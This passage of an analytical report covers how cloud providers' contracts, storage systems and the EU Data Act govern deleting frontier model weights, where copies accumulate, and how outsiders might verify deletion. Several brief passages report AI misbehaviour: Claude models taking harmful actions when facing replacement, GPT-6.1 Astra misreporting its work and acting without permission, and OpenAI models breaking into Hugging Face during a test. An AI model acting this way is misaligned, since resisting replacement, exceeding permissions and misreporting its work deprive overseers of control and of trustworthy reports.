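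Microsoft (2025) contractually promises deletion to customers whose subscriptions end. In its June 2026 customer agreement, AWS promises only to keep customers' data for a minimum time.

| Provider and event | What starts the clock | Published period | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, any deletion | The request | 24 hours | Marking data for deletion | Goal |
| Google Cloud, some services and requests | Marking | Up to 30 days | Recovery period | Description |
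| Google Cloud, any deletion | The request | About two months | Active systems | Description |
| Google Cloud, any deletion | The request | Six months | Backups | Design goal |
| Google Cloud, deletion during the contract | The moment the customer can no longer recover the data | At most 180 days | All Google's systems | Contract |
| Google Cloud, end of contract | The end date | Up to 30 days for recovery, then at most 180 | All Google's systems | Contract |
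| Azure and other Microsoft online services, end of subscription | The end date | 90 days kept, then deletion within 90 more | Data stored in the service | Contract |
| Azure, deletion during the subscription | – | None in the data protection contract | – | – |
| Microsoft 365, deletion by a user or administrator | The deletion | At most 30 days | Files, e-mails and other content | Company policy |
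| Microsoft 365, end of subscription | The end date | At most 180 days | All customer data | Company policy |
| Amazon S3, deletion by the customer | – | None | – | – |
| AWS, end of agreement | The end date | Kept for at least 30 days, no maximum | The customer's content | Contract |
| AWS, closed account | Closure | 90 days, then deletion with no completion date | Content left in the account | Description |

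### When Google's 180 days begin

Under the contract, Google's 180-day period starts when the customer has deleted the data and can no longer recover it. In a versioned bucket, a plain delete leaves an older version that the owner can restore, so it doesn't count as an instruction to Google to delete the data. The 180 days don't start until the owner can no longer restore that version, which could be years later.

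Soft deletion delays the start of the deletion period by a fixed time. Google's deadline falls 187 days after the delete command with the default soft-delete setting of seven days, and 270 days after it with the maximum of 90 days.

Google Cloud's public description of the process instead includes every stage in the 180 days, even a recovery period. The two versions give the same deadline only if the customer can't recover the data after deleting it. A cautious developer would plan for the later deadline.

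Deleting a whole project can also delay the deadline. According to Google's *User data deletion*, a guide to one of its migration tools, the customer can reverse the deletion for 30 days, after which Google deletes the project and everything in it. If the contract's 180 days are counted from the end of that period, Google has until day 210. Google also has up to 210 days when a contract ends, because it allows up to 30 days for recovery before the 180 days begin. If a second contract covers the same data, Google's duty to delete it starts only when both contracts have ended.

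The shorter periods in Google's description overlap, so adding them together overstates the total. Google counts both the two months for active systems and the six months for backups from the original request.

Even so, the figures are hard to reconcile. Google stops copying data into new backups once it has deleted the data from its active systems. If that deletion takes 60 days, a backup made on day 59 could still include the file, and Google could keep that backup for only 121 days if it had to expire by day 180. But in an earlier version of the description, Google (2018) wrote that its long-term backup systems keep snapshots for up to 180 days, so a snapshot from day 59 could last until day 239.

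Google doesn't explain how it avoids this. It might stop backing up data as soon as it marks the data for deletion, or keep only some snapshots for the full six months. In Cloud Storage, cryptographic erasure may also take effect before the backups expire.

The contract covers Google's own systems and makes customers responsible for any copies they store elsewhere. The deletion period for a second copy inside Google Cloud doesn't start until the customer deletes that copy too. If the law requires Google to store the data, the deadline doesn't apply, so a preservation order like the one against OpenAI could override it. The contract's definitions don't include "delete", and its section on deletion doesn't require Google to tell the customer when it has finished.

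### Azure and Microsoft 365

Microsoft's data protection contract covers its online services generally, including Azure. When a subscription ends, Microsoft keeps the data for 90 days in an account with limited functions so the customer can extract it. It then has another 90 days to delete the data. These periods don't apply to free trials or LinkedIn.

The first 90 days give customers time to move their data. If a developer cancels a subscription to get rid of a model, the model therefore stays in storage for three more months unless someone deletes it first. Microsoft says elsewhere that the final deletion includes cached and backup copies, which the contract's deletion clause doesn't mention.

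For customers who stay, the data protection contract guarantees that they can delete data but sets no deadline for Microsoft to remove the last internal copy. If an engineer deletes a weights file from Azure while the company keeps using Azure for other work, the 180-day deadline doesn't apply, because no subscription has ended.

Microsoft's published policy for its office software suite, Microsoft 365, is to keep content for at most 30 days after a user or administrator deletes it during a subscription. The policy doesn't apply to Azure storage, so a developer can't use the 30-day figure for weights in an Azure container.

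Microsoft's policy could still matter for the keys to model weights, because it counts passwords and encryption keys as customer content. If an engineer pasted a key into an e-mail and later deleted the message, the key could remain in Microsoft's systems for up to 30 days. Information that identifies users, such as their names, can remain for up to 180 days after an administrator deletes it.

Microsoft describes the data as "commercially unrecoverable" once the longest period has passed, but does not define the phrase. It could mean that no customer or ordinary recovery firm could retrieve the data, which would leave open whether a state laboratory could.

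Customers leaving Microsoft 365 can ask for faster deletion. Microsoft gives the administrator a lockout code and deletes all user data three days after the administrator enters it. Microsoft can therefore delete data much faster than its usual 180-day limit suggests, at least in this service. Most of the usual delay gives customers time to change their minds.

The start date of a deletion period can matter more than its length. Microsoft's *What happens to my data and access when my Windows 365 subscription ends?* gives the timetable for Windows 365, which rents out complete virtual PCs. If a customer turns off automatic renewal of an annual subscription, nothing changes until the subscription runs out. Users then typically keep normal access for 30 days, and administrators can reach the data for another 90 days.

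Suppose a company's annual subscription runs until 31 December 2027. If it turned off renewal on 1 February 2027, users could still open files on those PCs until 30 January 2028, and administrators could reach the data until 29 April 2028. If the company cancelled on 1 February instead, assuming its terms allowed that, Microsoft would have to delete all the data by 31 July 2027. Someone who knew only that the company had "ended the subscription in February" could be wrong about the deletion date by nine months or more.

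### What Amazon leaves unstated

AWS's *Deleting Amazon S3 objects* says that S3 will "permanently delete" an object from an unversioned bucket. It doesn't say how long this takes or whether the deletion includes internal copies, and it doesn't mention overwriting. Customers can find out when their requests begin to fail, but AWS gives no date by which the data will be gone from its drives.

Automatic expiry adds a delay of unknown length. According to AWS's *Expiring objects*, S3 queues an expired object from an unversioned bucket and removes it later. The customer stops paying for storage on the expiry date, even if S3 hasn't removed the object yet.

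Customers can also be billed for data after it is deleted. If an expiry rule removes a file from S3 Glacier Deep Archive after less than 180 days, AWS still charges for the full 180. A more useful record of deletion than the bill is the notification S3 can send when a rule permanently deletes a version of a file. It includes the date of that deletion, but not of any physical clean-up that follows.

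S3's expiry rules don't apply to any version of a file that is waiting to be replicated or has failed to replicate. A single failed copy to another region could keep a checkpoint that was due for deletion in storage until someone noticed.

Customers can also set S3 to keep between one and 100 older versions regardless of age. Suppose a team deletes older versions of a checkpoint after 30 days but always keeps the five most recent older versions. During training, each new upload pushes the oldest one out of that group. Once training ends and uploads stop, the last five older versions, which are the most similar to the finished model, stay indefinitely.

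The AWS customer agreement adds no deadline for deletion. For 30 days after the agreement ends, AWS promises not to remove the customer's content because of the termination, unless AWS ended the agreement for cause. This promise protects customers from losing data too soon, and AWS could keep the content for a year without breaking it.

AWS deletes the content of closed accounts after the usual 90 days, but doesn't say how long the deletion then takes or whether it includes backups.

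A company with many accounts may also have to close them in stages. AWS lets an organisation close 10% of its member accounts in any 30-day period, though the limit is never below ten accounts or above 1,000. A developer that kept 200 models in 200 separate accounts could close 20 every 30 days. The last 20 would close about nine months after the first 20, and their 90 days would begin only then.

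AWS (2025) published separate terms for its European Sovereign Cloud, a set of data centres that staff in the EU operate independently of the rest of AWS. Customers can use the service's controls to request deletion of their data until 90 days after the agreement ends. AWS commits to deleting the data on request, but again sets no deadline for completing the deletion.

These terms also define customer data as *personal* data that the customer uploads, so the deletion clause may not cover weights. Microsoft's definition includes all data a customer provides through its online services, and Google Cloud's is similarly broad.

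AWS promises in its European terms to erase or destroy storage media before final disposal, so that nobody can retrieve customer data from them. But a drive may remain in use for years after a customer deletes a file, and AWS gives no date for disposing of the drive.

A developer that had to tell a regulator when its weights would be gone could quote a contractual deadline from Google but not from AWS. This doesn't show that AWS deletes data more slowly than Google or Microsoft, since S3 may remove a file from every internal system within hours.

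### What the EU Data Act adds

Since 12 September 2025, Article 25 of the EU Data Act has required cloud contracts to include a clause guaranteeing "full erasure" of a departing customer's exportable data and digital assets. The provider must erase them after a period in which the customer can retrieve its data, provided that any switch to another provider or to the customer's own machines has succeeded. Customers can also give notice that they only want their data erased.

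Exportable data includes what customers put into a service and what they produce by using it, but not the trade secrets or intellectual property of the provider or third parties. A developer's own weights should normally qualify, including weights it trained on rented machines. A company that only stores a model under licence may have a weaker claim.

The Act limits the notice period to two months and, in ordinary cases, the transition to the new provider to 30 days. The customer then gets at least 30 days to retrieve data. If a provider used the full notice and transition periods, about four months could pass before it had to begin erasing data. The parties can agree on a later date for erasure.

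Article 25 sets no deadline for finishing the erasure and doesn't mention backups. It also concerns customers leaving a service, so a developer who deletes one model and stays with the same provider still depends mainly on the provider's own terms.

### Limits, not measurements

None of these published periods is a measurement. Google, Microsoft and AWS give no measured deletion times alongside these periods, and cite no independent test of whether they meet them. A provider could measure deletion by placing several thousand test files in its systems, deleting them, recording when the last readable copy of each disappeared, and publishing the typical and longest times.

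Google's figures have also barely changed. Its 2018 paper gave the 24-hour goal, the 30-day recovery period, the two months for active systems and the 180-day limit, and the May 2024 version kept all four. Measured times would probably have changed as Google replaced hardware and software over those six years, so the figures look more like limits with a safety margin. If so, most files may disappear well before the deadline.

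The Google Music recovery of 2012 comes closest to a measurement, but it shows only that one consumer service's deleted data stayed on tape for at least about a month.

Outsiders can time only the stages of deletion they can see. Bonneau and colleagues could test photo websites through each picture's saved address, but a cloud customer has no address for a provider's backup. A failed download on day 200 therefore wouldn't show whether the backup still held the file.

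This also weakens the contractual promises, because a customer could claim a breach of contract if Google missed its deadline, but would be unlikely to find out without an audit, a leak or a theft.

Compensation might also be small compared with the harm. AWS limits most claims under its customer agreement to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months for the services that caused the problem, and it excludes claims for the value of the customer's content. If a customer stored one terabyte at two cents per gigabyte per month, the limit would be $240. A large developer would pay AWS far more, but the limit would still depend on its bills and not on the damage a stolen model could do.

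### Working out the date

A developer that knows where its copies are can combine these periods into a single date. For each copy i, let s be the date its clock starts, r the time for which someone keeps it, and c the longest the provider may take to clean up afterwards. All known copies should be gone by

T = max over i of (sᵢ + rᵢ + cᵢ)

In words, the date for the whole set is the latest of the dates for the individual copies.

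Suppose a developer stores all its data with Google and deletes a weights file on 1 January 2027 from an unversioned bucket with seven-day soft deletion. The developer's backup software made a second copy the night before, which the developer keeps for 365 days. A third copy is in an archive, under a seven-year write-once lock that the developer set on 1 October 2026. Soft deletion is off for the backup and the archive, and the developer deletes each of those two copies on the first day its backup schedule or lock allows.

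| Copy | Clock starts (s) | Kept for (r) | Google's limit (c) | Gone by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original file | 1 January 2027 | 7 days | 180 days | 7 July 2027 |
| Developer's backup | 31 December 2026 | 365 days | 180 days | 28 June 2028 |
| Locked archive | 1 October 2026 | 7 years | 180 days | 30 March 2034 |

T is therefore 30 March 2034, more than seven years after the developer deleted the original. Even if Google meets its 180-day deadline for all three copies, someone could still download the model from the archive in 2033. The 180 days start only when a copy becomes unrecoverable, so the deadline doesn't limit how long the developer keeps the copies it has made.

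T depends mainly on the length of the lock, which the developer chose. If Google cut its deletion limit from 180 days to 30, T would still be as late as 31 October 2033. Deleting the backup on 1 January 2027 wouldn't change T, though it would leave one fewer copy to guard in the meantime.

The dates also depend on someone remembering to delete the archived copy or setting a rule to delete it, because the lock's expiry only allows deletion. If the copy weren't deleted until October 2034, the final date would slip by a year. The engineer who set the lock in 2026 may have left the company long before then.

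If the archive were in S3, the developer couldn't calculate T, because AWS publishes no limit to use for c. Anyone with permission could delete the file on or after 1 October 2033. The developer could report the date it would order the deletion, but would have to estimate the rest.

Copies with no expiry date cause a similar problem. If r is unlimited, so is T. Ordinary settings can cause this, such as the rule that always keeps the five most recent older checkpoints. The developer can't give a deletion date until it finds and changes that rule.

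Cryptographic erasure could make the date much earlier, even for the locked archive, if one key protected all three copies and only the developer held it. The developer would then apply the same formula to every copy of the key. If the last copy was in a deleted Microsoft 365 e-mail, it should be gone within 30 days, but a copy in a laptop backup could last as long as the backup.

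## Where the copies of a frontier model's weights are kept

A developer needs a complete list of a model's copies before it can set a date by which the model will be gone. Training leaves checkpoints, testing and further training produce variants, and every machine that answers users' requests needs the weights. Cloud companies that sell access to the model may hold more copies in accounts the developer can't open.

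### How large the files are

The size of a weights file is the number of parameters (another name for the individual weights) multiplied by the number of bytes that each one takes up:

size = N × b

A trillion parameters take up 500 GB at half a byte each, or one terabyte at one byte each. Barnett's estimate of around one terabyte for the top open models could therefore mean one trillion parameters or two trillion, so file size alone isn't enough to work out how many parameters a model has.

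In a full training checkpoint, which also holds the data for resuming the run, b is commonly 14 bytes.

| Stored for each parameter | Bytes |
|---|---|
| The weight in 16-bit form, used for most calculations | 2 |
| The same weight in 32-bit form | 4 |
| Adam's running average of the gradient | 4 |
| Adam's running average of the squared gradient | 4 |
| Total | 14 |

The gradient measures how the model's error would change if the weight changed slightly, and Adam uses the two averages to decide how far to move each weight. The 32-bit copy is needed because these moves can be too small for the 16-bit format that most developers use. In that format, the next number above 1 is about 1.008, so adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 would round back to 1. The 32-bit copy records such small changes until they add up to one that the 16-bit format can represent.

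A full checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model thus takes up 14 TB, and a 40 TB tape cartridge would hold two of them. The same calculation gives 2.46 TB for a full checkpoint of BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model that the research project BigScience trained in 2022, and 352 GB for its 16-bit weights alone. BigScience lists 2.3 TB and 329 GB, which is about what the calculation gives in binary gigabytes, each 7% larger than an ordinary gigabyte.

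Not all checkpoints take 14 bytes per weight. Some software leaves out the 16-bit copy, which it can recreate from the 32-bit one, and so needs 12 bytes. Muon, a newer training method, keeps one running average instead of two for most weights. Running the model requires only the 16-bit copy, so a thief who obtained a 14 TB checkpoint would need only 2 TB of it to use the model.

### Checkpoints from training

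Saving a 14 TB checkpoint to a single hard disk would take more than 19 hours at 200 MB a second. Training software avoids this by splitting the checkpoint across machines. In a cluster of 1,000 machines, each would save about 14 GB to its own flash drive, which would take about 14 seconds at 1 GB a second. The machines then resume training and upload their pieces to an object store in the background. Some systems also keep each piece on a second machine, so that one failure doesn't ruin the checkpoint.

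Each checkpoint can therefore exist in two places, as complete files in a bucket and as pieces on the cluster's local drives. A single drive with a thousandth of the model is of little use, but together the drives hold the whole model, and they are usually in the same building. If the developer rents the cluster, its owner has to erase the drives before the next customer uses them.

BigScience saved a checkpoint of BLOOM every three hours for about three and a half months, or roughly 850 times. For a trillion-parameter model, with checkpoints of 14 TB each, that many would fill 12 petabytes, so developers of larger models have good reason to delete most of them during training. If a developer trained such a model for 100 days and kept one checkpoint per day, the 100 checkpoints would take up 1.4 petabytes and cost $28,000 a month to store at two cents per gigabyte. That is small compared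 with the cost of a frontier training run, so the developer would have no pressing financial reason to delete them afterwards.

How many of the 100 checkpoints the developer would have to delete depends on the purpose. To stop people from using the model, the last few matter most, since an early checkpoint might produce little more than clumsy text. But someone with the training data and code could finish the run from the day 90 checkpoint with a tenth of the original computing power, or from the day 50 checkpoint with half. To stop anyone from rebuilding the model with less computing power than the original run used, the developer would have to delete all 100 checkpoints, which would still leave the data and code.

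Training also has several phases, each starting from the output of the one before. A developer typically trains a base model on a huge body of text and then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training rewards good results. If the developer deletes the final model but keeps the base model, it only needs to repeat the later phases.

Checkpoints also let developers stop a run and continue it later. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks after a security incident in July 2026, and held back certain larger reinforcement learning runs for longer. It restarted one large run on 28 August. If OpenAI continued from where it had stopped, as "restarted" suggests, the partly trained model was stored as a checkpoint during the pause. Someone who saw only idle processors could have concluded that OpenAI had abandoned the model.

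According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company has also tightened the protection of its checkpoints by encrypting those of GPT-6 Astra and strengthening access controls. It did so because Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. The encryption guards against theft, but it could also allow cryptographic erasure. This would be easiest if one key protected all the checkpoints. If each team kept its own keys, OpenAI would have to find them all.

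### Variants and compressed versions

Before releasing a model, a developer tries many versions of it. Different teams train it further for programming, conversation or safety, and testers compare the results. Testers may also use a version that refuses fewer requests, to see what the model could do for someone who got around its safeguards. Each version is a complete set of weights unless the developer stored only the changes.

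One common way to store only the changes is an adapter. Most of a model's weights are in large tables of numbers called matrices. Instead of altering a matrix W, the software trains two much thinner matrices, B and A, and adds their product:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, it contains 100 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, they contain 320,000 numbers in total, about 0.3% as many. An adapter doesn't work without the original model, so deleting every copy of that model also disables its adapters.

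However, engineers often merge an adapter into the model by calculating W′ and saving it in full. The merged file works without the original. Someone who has both the merged file and the adapter can also subtract BA from W′ to recover W, apart from small rounding errors. A developer who deletes the original but forgets a merged version has therefore kept nearly all of the original model.

Compression produces another kind of variant. Serving a model costs less if its weights take up less memory, so engineers replace each weight w with a small whole number q and give a group of weights a shared scale s:

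q = round(w / s), and the model then uses s × q in place of w

With a scale of 0.1, a weight of 0.37 is stored as 4, which the model uses as 0.4. Four bits can represent the whole numbers from −8 to 7, so each weight needs half a byte. If every 32 weights share a two-byte scale, a trillion-parameter model shrinks to about 560 GB, slightly more than a quarter of its 16-bit size.

Nobody can recover the exact original weights from a compressed file, because many different weights round to the same number, but a well-compressed version usually performs nearly as well. A hash search like the one that could find leftover chunks on Hugging Face would miss the compressed version, because hardly any of its bytes match the original's. The searcher would need hashes of every version the developer had made, and still wouldn't find a new one, which an outsider could make in a few hours.

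Distilled models are even harder to classify. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. If the teacher gives "river" a 70% chance of being the next word and "stream" a 20% chance, the student learns to give similar chances. The student is usually smaller and contains none of the teacher's weights, but it gains some of the teacher's abilities.

Whether a student must be deleted along with its teacher again depends on why the developer is deleting the teacher. If the teacher is dangerous because it can break into well-protected computers, a student that learned only to summarise documents may not have that skill, while one that learned from the teacher's programming work may have much of it. The developer would have to test each student, so it would need a record of which models learned from which. A clause ordering the deletion of "the weights"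 doesn't obviously cover a distilled model. It should cover a merged or compressed one, although a careful drafter would name both.

### The machines that run the model

A developer needs the weights on every group of machines that runs the model. Suppose the model has a trillion parameters stored at one byte each, so its weights take up 1,000 GB. A machine with eight graphics processors, each with 192 GB of memory, has 1,536 GB in total, which is enough for the weights and the data from users' conversations.

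Each machine probably also keeps a copy of the weights on a local drive, so that it can restart without downloading them again. Loading a terabyte from flash storage at 10 GB a second takes 100 seconds. A company with 1,000 such machines would have 1,000 complete copies of the model on local drives and another 1,000 in memory. Each of these local drives would hold the entire model, unlike the drives in a training cluster, which each hold only a small part of a checkpoint.

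Copies in memory disappear soon after a machine loses power, unless it crashes first and saves its memory to disk for debugging. Copies on local drives survive until other data overwrites them, and flash drives may keep old data in areas that ordinary commands can't reach.

A machine that has already loaded the model can keep answering requests even after the developer has emptied every bucket, destroyed the storage keys and waited out the provider's 180-day deletion period.

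### Copies held by cloud partners

Many companies use AI models through a cloud provider. Amazon's service for this, Bedrock, offers models from many developers. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, Bedrock keeps each developer's models in a separate deployment account that the developer can't access.

The separation reassures customers, who don't want a model's developer to read their prompts. But the developer also can't delete these copies itself or check whether AWS has deleted them, though its contract may require AWS to do so. Poolside, which develops models for programmers, says its models are encrypted inside such an account.

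Bedrock probably keeps these models in ordinary Amazon storage. AWS Community's *Deep-dive within Amazon Bedrock security architecture* describes the original model as stored in one S3 bucket and customers' tuned versions in another, though part of this design is the author's guesswork. If so, everything about versions, delete markers and replication in S3 applies to these models too. A provider that serves a model from several regions will also normally store a copy in each, because loading a terabyte from another continent whenever a machine starts would be slow.

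Bedrock's customers can create further copies. When a customer tunes a model on the service, AWS makes what it calls "a private copy" for that customer, which may be a complete set of weights or only an adapter. AWS says customers can also copy a tuned model and encrypt it with a key they control. The customer, not the developer or AWS, decides how long to keep that key. If 500 companies have tuned a model, withdrawing it completely means removing 500 private versions that those companies paid for and may depend on.

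Google and Microsoft also sell access to other developers' models. A cloud company can run the model on its own machines, which requires a copy of the weights, or forward each request to the developer, which doesn't require one. Customers get the same answers either way, so a list of the companies that sell access to a model doesn't show which of them hold its weights.

A developer may share even an unreleased model's weights with a partner. In an October 2023 blog post quoted by VentureBeat, OpenAI said it didn't distribute the weights of such models outside OpenAI and Microsoft. Each company had its own storage systems, backups and employees. OpenAI's arrangements may have changed in the three years since.

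### Adding up the copies

The following numbers are invented, but they show how copies could mount up for one trillion-parameter model.

| Where the copies are | Complete models | Size of each | Total | Who can delete them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily checkpoints in a bucket | 100 | 14 TB | 1,400 TB | Developer |
| Fine-tuned and test versions | 20 | 2 TB | 40 TB | Developer |
| Finished weights in two regions | 2 | 2 TB | 4 TB | Developer |
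| Compressed version in five regions | 5 | 1 TB | 5 TB | Developer |
| Local drives of 1,000 serving machines | 1,000 | 1 TB | 1,000 TB | Developer |
| Two cloud partners, ten regions each | 20 | 1 TB | 20 TB | Partners |
| Local drives of partners' 500 serving machines | 500 | 1 TB | 500 TB | Partners |

The developer and its partners hold 1,647 complete copies of the model, and the partners control nearly a third of them. The table counts each stored file once, although the storage service keeps replicas of it. It also leaves out old file versions, snapshots, backups, copies in memory, customers' tuned versions and pieces of checkpoints on the training cluster.

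Deleting the copies in different rows takes different kinds of work. The 1,500 copies on serving machines are alike, so a program that manages the whole fleet can erase them in the same way, provided that no machine is switched off or away for repair at the time. The 20 fine-tuned and test versions take up little space, but they may have unhelpful names and belong to people who have since changed jobs. A developer is more likely to overlook one of those 20 than 1,000 servers that it pays for every day.

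### What developers say about keeping weights

Anthropic pledged in its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published on 4 November 2025, to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The pledge also covers models that it deploys for significant internal use from that date on.

Anthropic gave several reasons for preserving the weights. Some users value particular models, and researchers can still learn from old ones. In tests, some Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other way to object, and Anthropic hopes that preservation will make retirement less of a threat to them. Its most speculative reason is that models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally.

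The November announcement listed no exceptions. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the character and values the company wants the model to have. It restates the pledge with an exception for extreme cases such as a legal requirement. Anthropic could therefore delete a model without breaking the pledge if a court or a treaty required it.

For 16 weeks, until Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, the pledge existed alongside the company's older promise to delete weights it couldn't protect. The two would have conflicted if Anthropic had been using a powerful model internally and then found that it couldn't secure the model adequately, because the pledge required keeping the weights and the older promise required deleting them. Nothing suggests that this happened.

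Anthropic could honour the pledge by keeping one well-guarded copy of each model and a backup. The pledge doesn't require it to keep training checkpoints, compressed versions or files on serving machines. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full retirement process. Retiring a model frees most of its serving machines for other work, so the number of copies should fall sharply even though the model is preserved.

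The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, objects that the models' survival depends on Anthropic's. He suggests that the company also arrange for someone else to take over the weights if it closes and hold them until they are safe to release. That would protect the models better, but another organisation would then have custody of the weights, and anyone later confirming their deletion would have to check there too.

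In July 2026, several of OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking abilities. One was a research prototype that OpenAI had never meant to release. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the prototype from research access. These steps fall short of deletion because they can be reversed. Someone with the key and the right permissions could decrypt the weights and run the model again, which OpenAI may well want to do as it investigates.

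Two months later, on 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due out in October, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety*, draws on a Wall Street Journal report to explain that the model had become worse in two respects: it wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done, and it sometimes went ahead with a task without asking permission, even when the tools it used might be unsafe.

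Cancelling a release doesn't delete the model's files, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have said publicly what it did with them. It had reasons to keep them. Engineers need the model to study why it became less honest, and they may want to compare its checkpoints to find out when the problem began. The company might also use the model internally or train it further. Pearl describes defects that would make the model an unreliable product, and nobody has reported that OpenAI considered it too dangerous to store.

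A model that headlines call "scrapped" or "shelved" may still exist. Even if OpenAI deleted GPT-6.1 Astra, the company would still have the earlier models and checkpoints used to build it, unless it deleted those too. Its engineers could probably use them to produce something similar for much less than the original cost.

### Keeping the weights in fewer places

A developer can make its model's weights easier to delete later by keeping all copies on a small number of systems. RAND, an American research institute, recommended this in a 2024 report on protecting weights from theft, along with controlled access and constant monitoring for those systems. Each additional copy gives an attacker another target, and RAND's researchers identified about 40 ways of attacking a company to get its weights, according to VentureBeat.

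The same measure would help with deletion, because a developer who knows that weights may be stored in only three places has to delete them only from those three. Monitoring also helps. If the storage system records every read of the complete file, the developer can trace where copies went, and any gap in the records shows where to look more closely. The records have to start when training does, because unrecorded downloads can't be reconstructed later.

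In the invented example, the biggest reduction would come from having the serving machines load the weights over the network straight into memory, without ever writing them to a local drive. This would eliminate 1,500 of the 1,647 stored copies, but the machines would start more slowly. One machine with a 100-gigabit connection could load a terabyte in 80 seconds. After a power cut, however, all 1,500 machines would request the weights at once, and the central store would have to send 1.5 petabytes. Engineers could reduce that load by letting the machines pass the weights to one another. Alternatively, the machines could keep encrypted local copies, fetch the key each time they start, and hold it only in memory.

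Fewer copies also make accidental loss more likely. A developer who has promised to preserve a model, or has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it, will want at least one backup away from the main store. One backup in a known place is compatible with RAND's advice. It is harder to prevent teams from making their own copies, which they tend to do when the official store is slow or hard to use.

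RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a stricter design to protect trained models from the most capable states. It would keep the weights in a purpose-built facility with fixed software, few outside connections and restricted physical access. Data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction, would separate parts of the system. RAND recommends such facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because the restrictions make them unsuitable for most ordinary services.

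A model that had only ever existed in a building like that would be much easier to destroy, since the owner could erase or shred every drive inside. But the facility is for running models that a developer has already trained on a cluster somewhere else, and the checkpoints from that cluster need the same care.

### Published weights

All of this depends on the developer knowing who has the weights, which it can't once it has published them for anyone to download. When OpenAI delayed an open model in 2025 to run more safety tests, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (The Hans India, *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*).

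A developer can ask Hugging Face to take down a repository, and the site can block further downloads. Neither can delete the copies that people have already downloaded, compressed, merged with other models or shared with friends. Cryptographic erasure doesn't help either, because the developer published the weights unencrypted. The developer could change the licence or go to court, but a court can only give orders to people who have been identified.

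## What an outside party can check

A developer that has kept its weights private and deleted every copy it knows of still has to convince other people that the model is gone. One surviving file would disprove the claim, and whoever found it could identify it by comparing its hash with the original's or by running it. Proving that no copy exists is much harder, because the weights fit on a portable drive that could be anywhere. A search can prove this only if the searcher knows every place a copy could be and can look in all of them.

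A search that finds nothing is still evidence. Its strength depends on how likely the search was to find a copy if there was one. Let p be the chance, before the search, that a copy survives, and d the chance that the search would detect it. After a clean search, the chance that a copy survives is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose an inspector starts with a 50% estimate that a copy survives. If the search would detect a surviving copy 80% of the time, a clean result lowers that estimate to about 17%. If it would detect one only 10% of the time, the estimate falls only to 47%. A search of the developer's storage buckets might have a high chance of finding a forgotten checkpoint and no chance of finding a copy on a drive in an employee's desk.

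### A formal definition of deletion

An inspector needs to know what counts as deletion before checking for it. Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020) define it precisely in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, but they assume that the company holding the data is honest. They say that proving deletion to someone else is impossible in general, because a dishonest company could always make secret copies. Their definition is meant to help an honest company tell whether its own systems delete data properly.

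It compares two imaginary worlds. In the "real" world, an owner gives data to a company and later asks for its deletion. In the "ideal" world, the owner never contacts the company at all. The company is deletion-compliant if nobody could tell afterwards which world they were in, even by examining the company's memory and everything that the rest of the world has seen. For any test D that looks at this evidence and answers 1 or 0, the definition requires

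|Pr[D(real) = 1] − Pr[D(ideal) = 1]| ≤ ε(λ)

Here Pr means probability, λ is a security setting such as the length of a key, and ε(λ) is a number that shrinks very quickly as λ grows. If some test returned 1 for 60% of real cases and 50% of ideal ones at every λ, the gap would stay at 0.1 and the company would fail the requirement.

A company can fail Garg and colleagues' test even after erasing a file, because the gap left among files stored side by side can reveal the erased file's size and sometimes its owner. They suggest "history-independent" storage, whose layout depends only on its current contents. To pass, the company must also remove whatever it derived from the data, which they note is more than the GDPR requires. For a model's weights, that would include compressed versions and probably distilled models. A provider whose backups still held the weights would also fail.

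The basic definition also forbids the company from sharing the data, because it couldn't then ensure that every copy was deleted. A weaker version allows sharing if the company makes reasonable efforts to pass on deletion requests. A developer that had given its weights to cloud partners could meet only the weaker version.

The definition rules out the kind of record that an inspector needs. A company that logs the deletion of a model on 1 March fails the test, because the log shows that the model once existed. The owner could keep a receipt, since the comparison leaves out the owner's own records, but the definition assumes that the owner sends nothing to third parties. Godin and Lamontagne (2022), in *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy*, argue that deleting data and hiding that it ever existed are separate aims. They propose a definition that covers only deletion, which a wider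 range of companies could meet.

Neither definition gives an outsider a way to tell whether a company is lying about having deleted data. But Garg and colleagues point out that a company can't delete data if it doesn't know where the data is, so compliance requires careful records from the day the data arrives. An inspector can at least ask to see those records.

### Logs and acknowledgements

The simplest evidence is the developer's log of delete commands. A good log shows who deleted which version of which file, when, and whether the service reported success. An outsider who relies on it must trust that the developer hasn't altered it and that the provider recorded events correctly.

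Developers can make later changes to a log detectable by chaining its entries together. Each entry eᵢ gets a hash that also depends on the hash before it:

Hᵢ = hash(Hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

If the developer gives an inspector the latest hash from its log every day, it can't later change or remove an old entry without creating a mismatch with the inspector's hashes. These hashes don't show that the log is complete. AWS's logging service, CloudTrail, doesn't record reads and deletions of individual S3 objects unless the customer turns that on. A log of 300 successful deletions wouldn't reveal a copy that an engineer downloaded before logging began. An inspector may learn more from records of reads than from records of deletions, because reads show where copies might have gone.

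A provider has its own records, such as the acknowledgements that Google Cloud collects from its products when a customer deletes a project. These pass between Google's own systems, so an outsider who relied on them would have to trust that Google's software works and that Google is honest.

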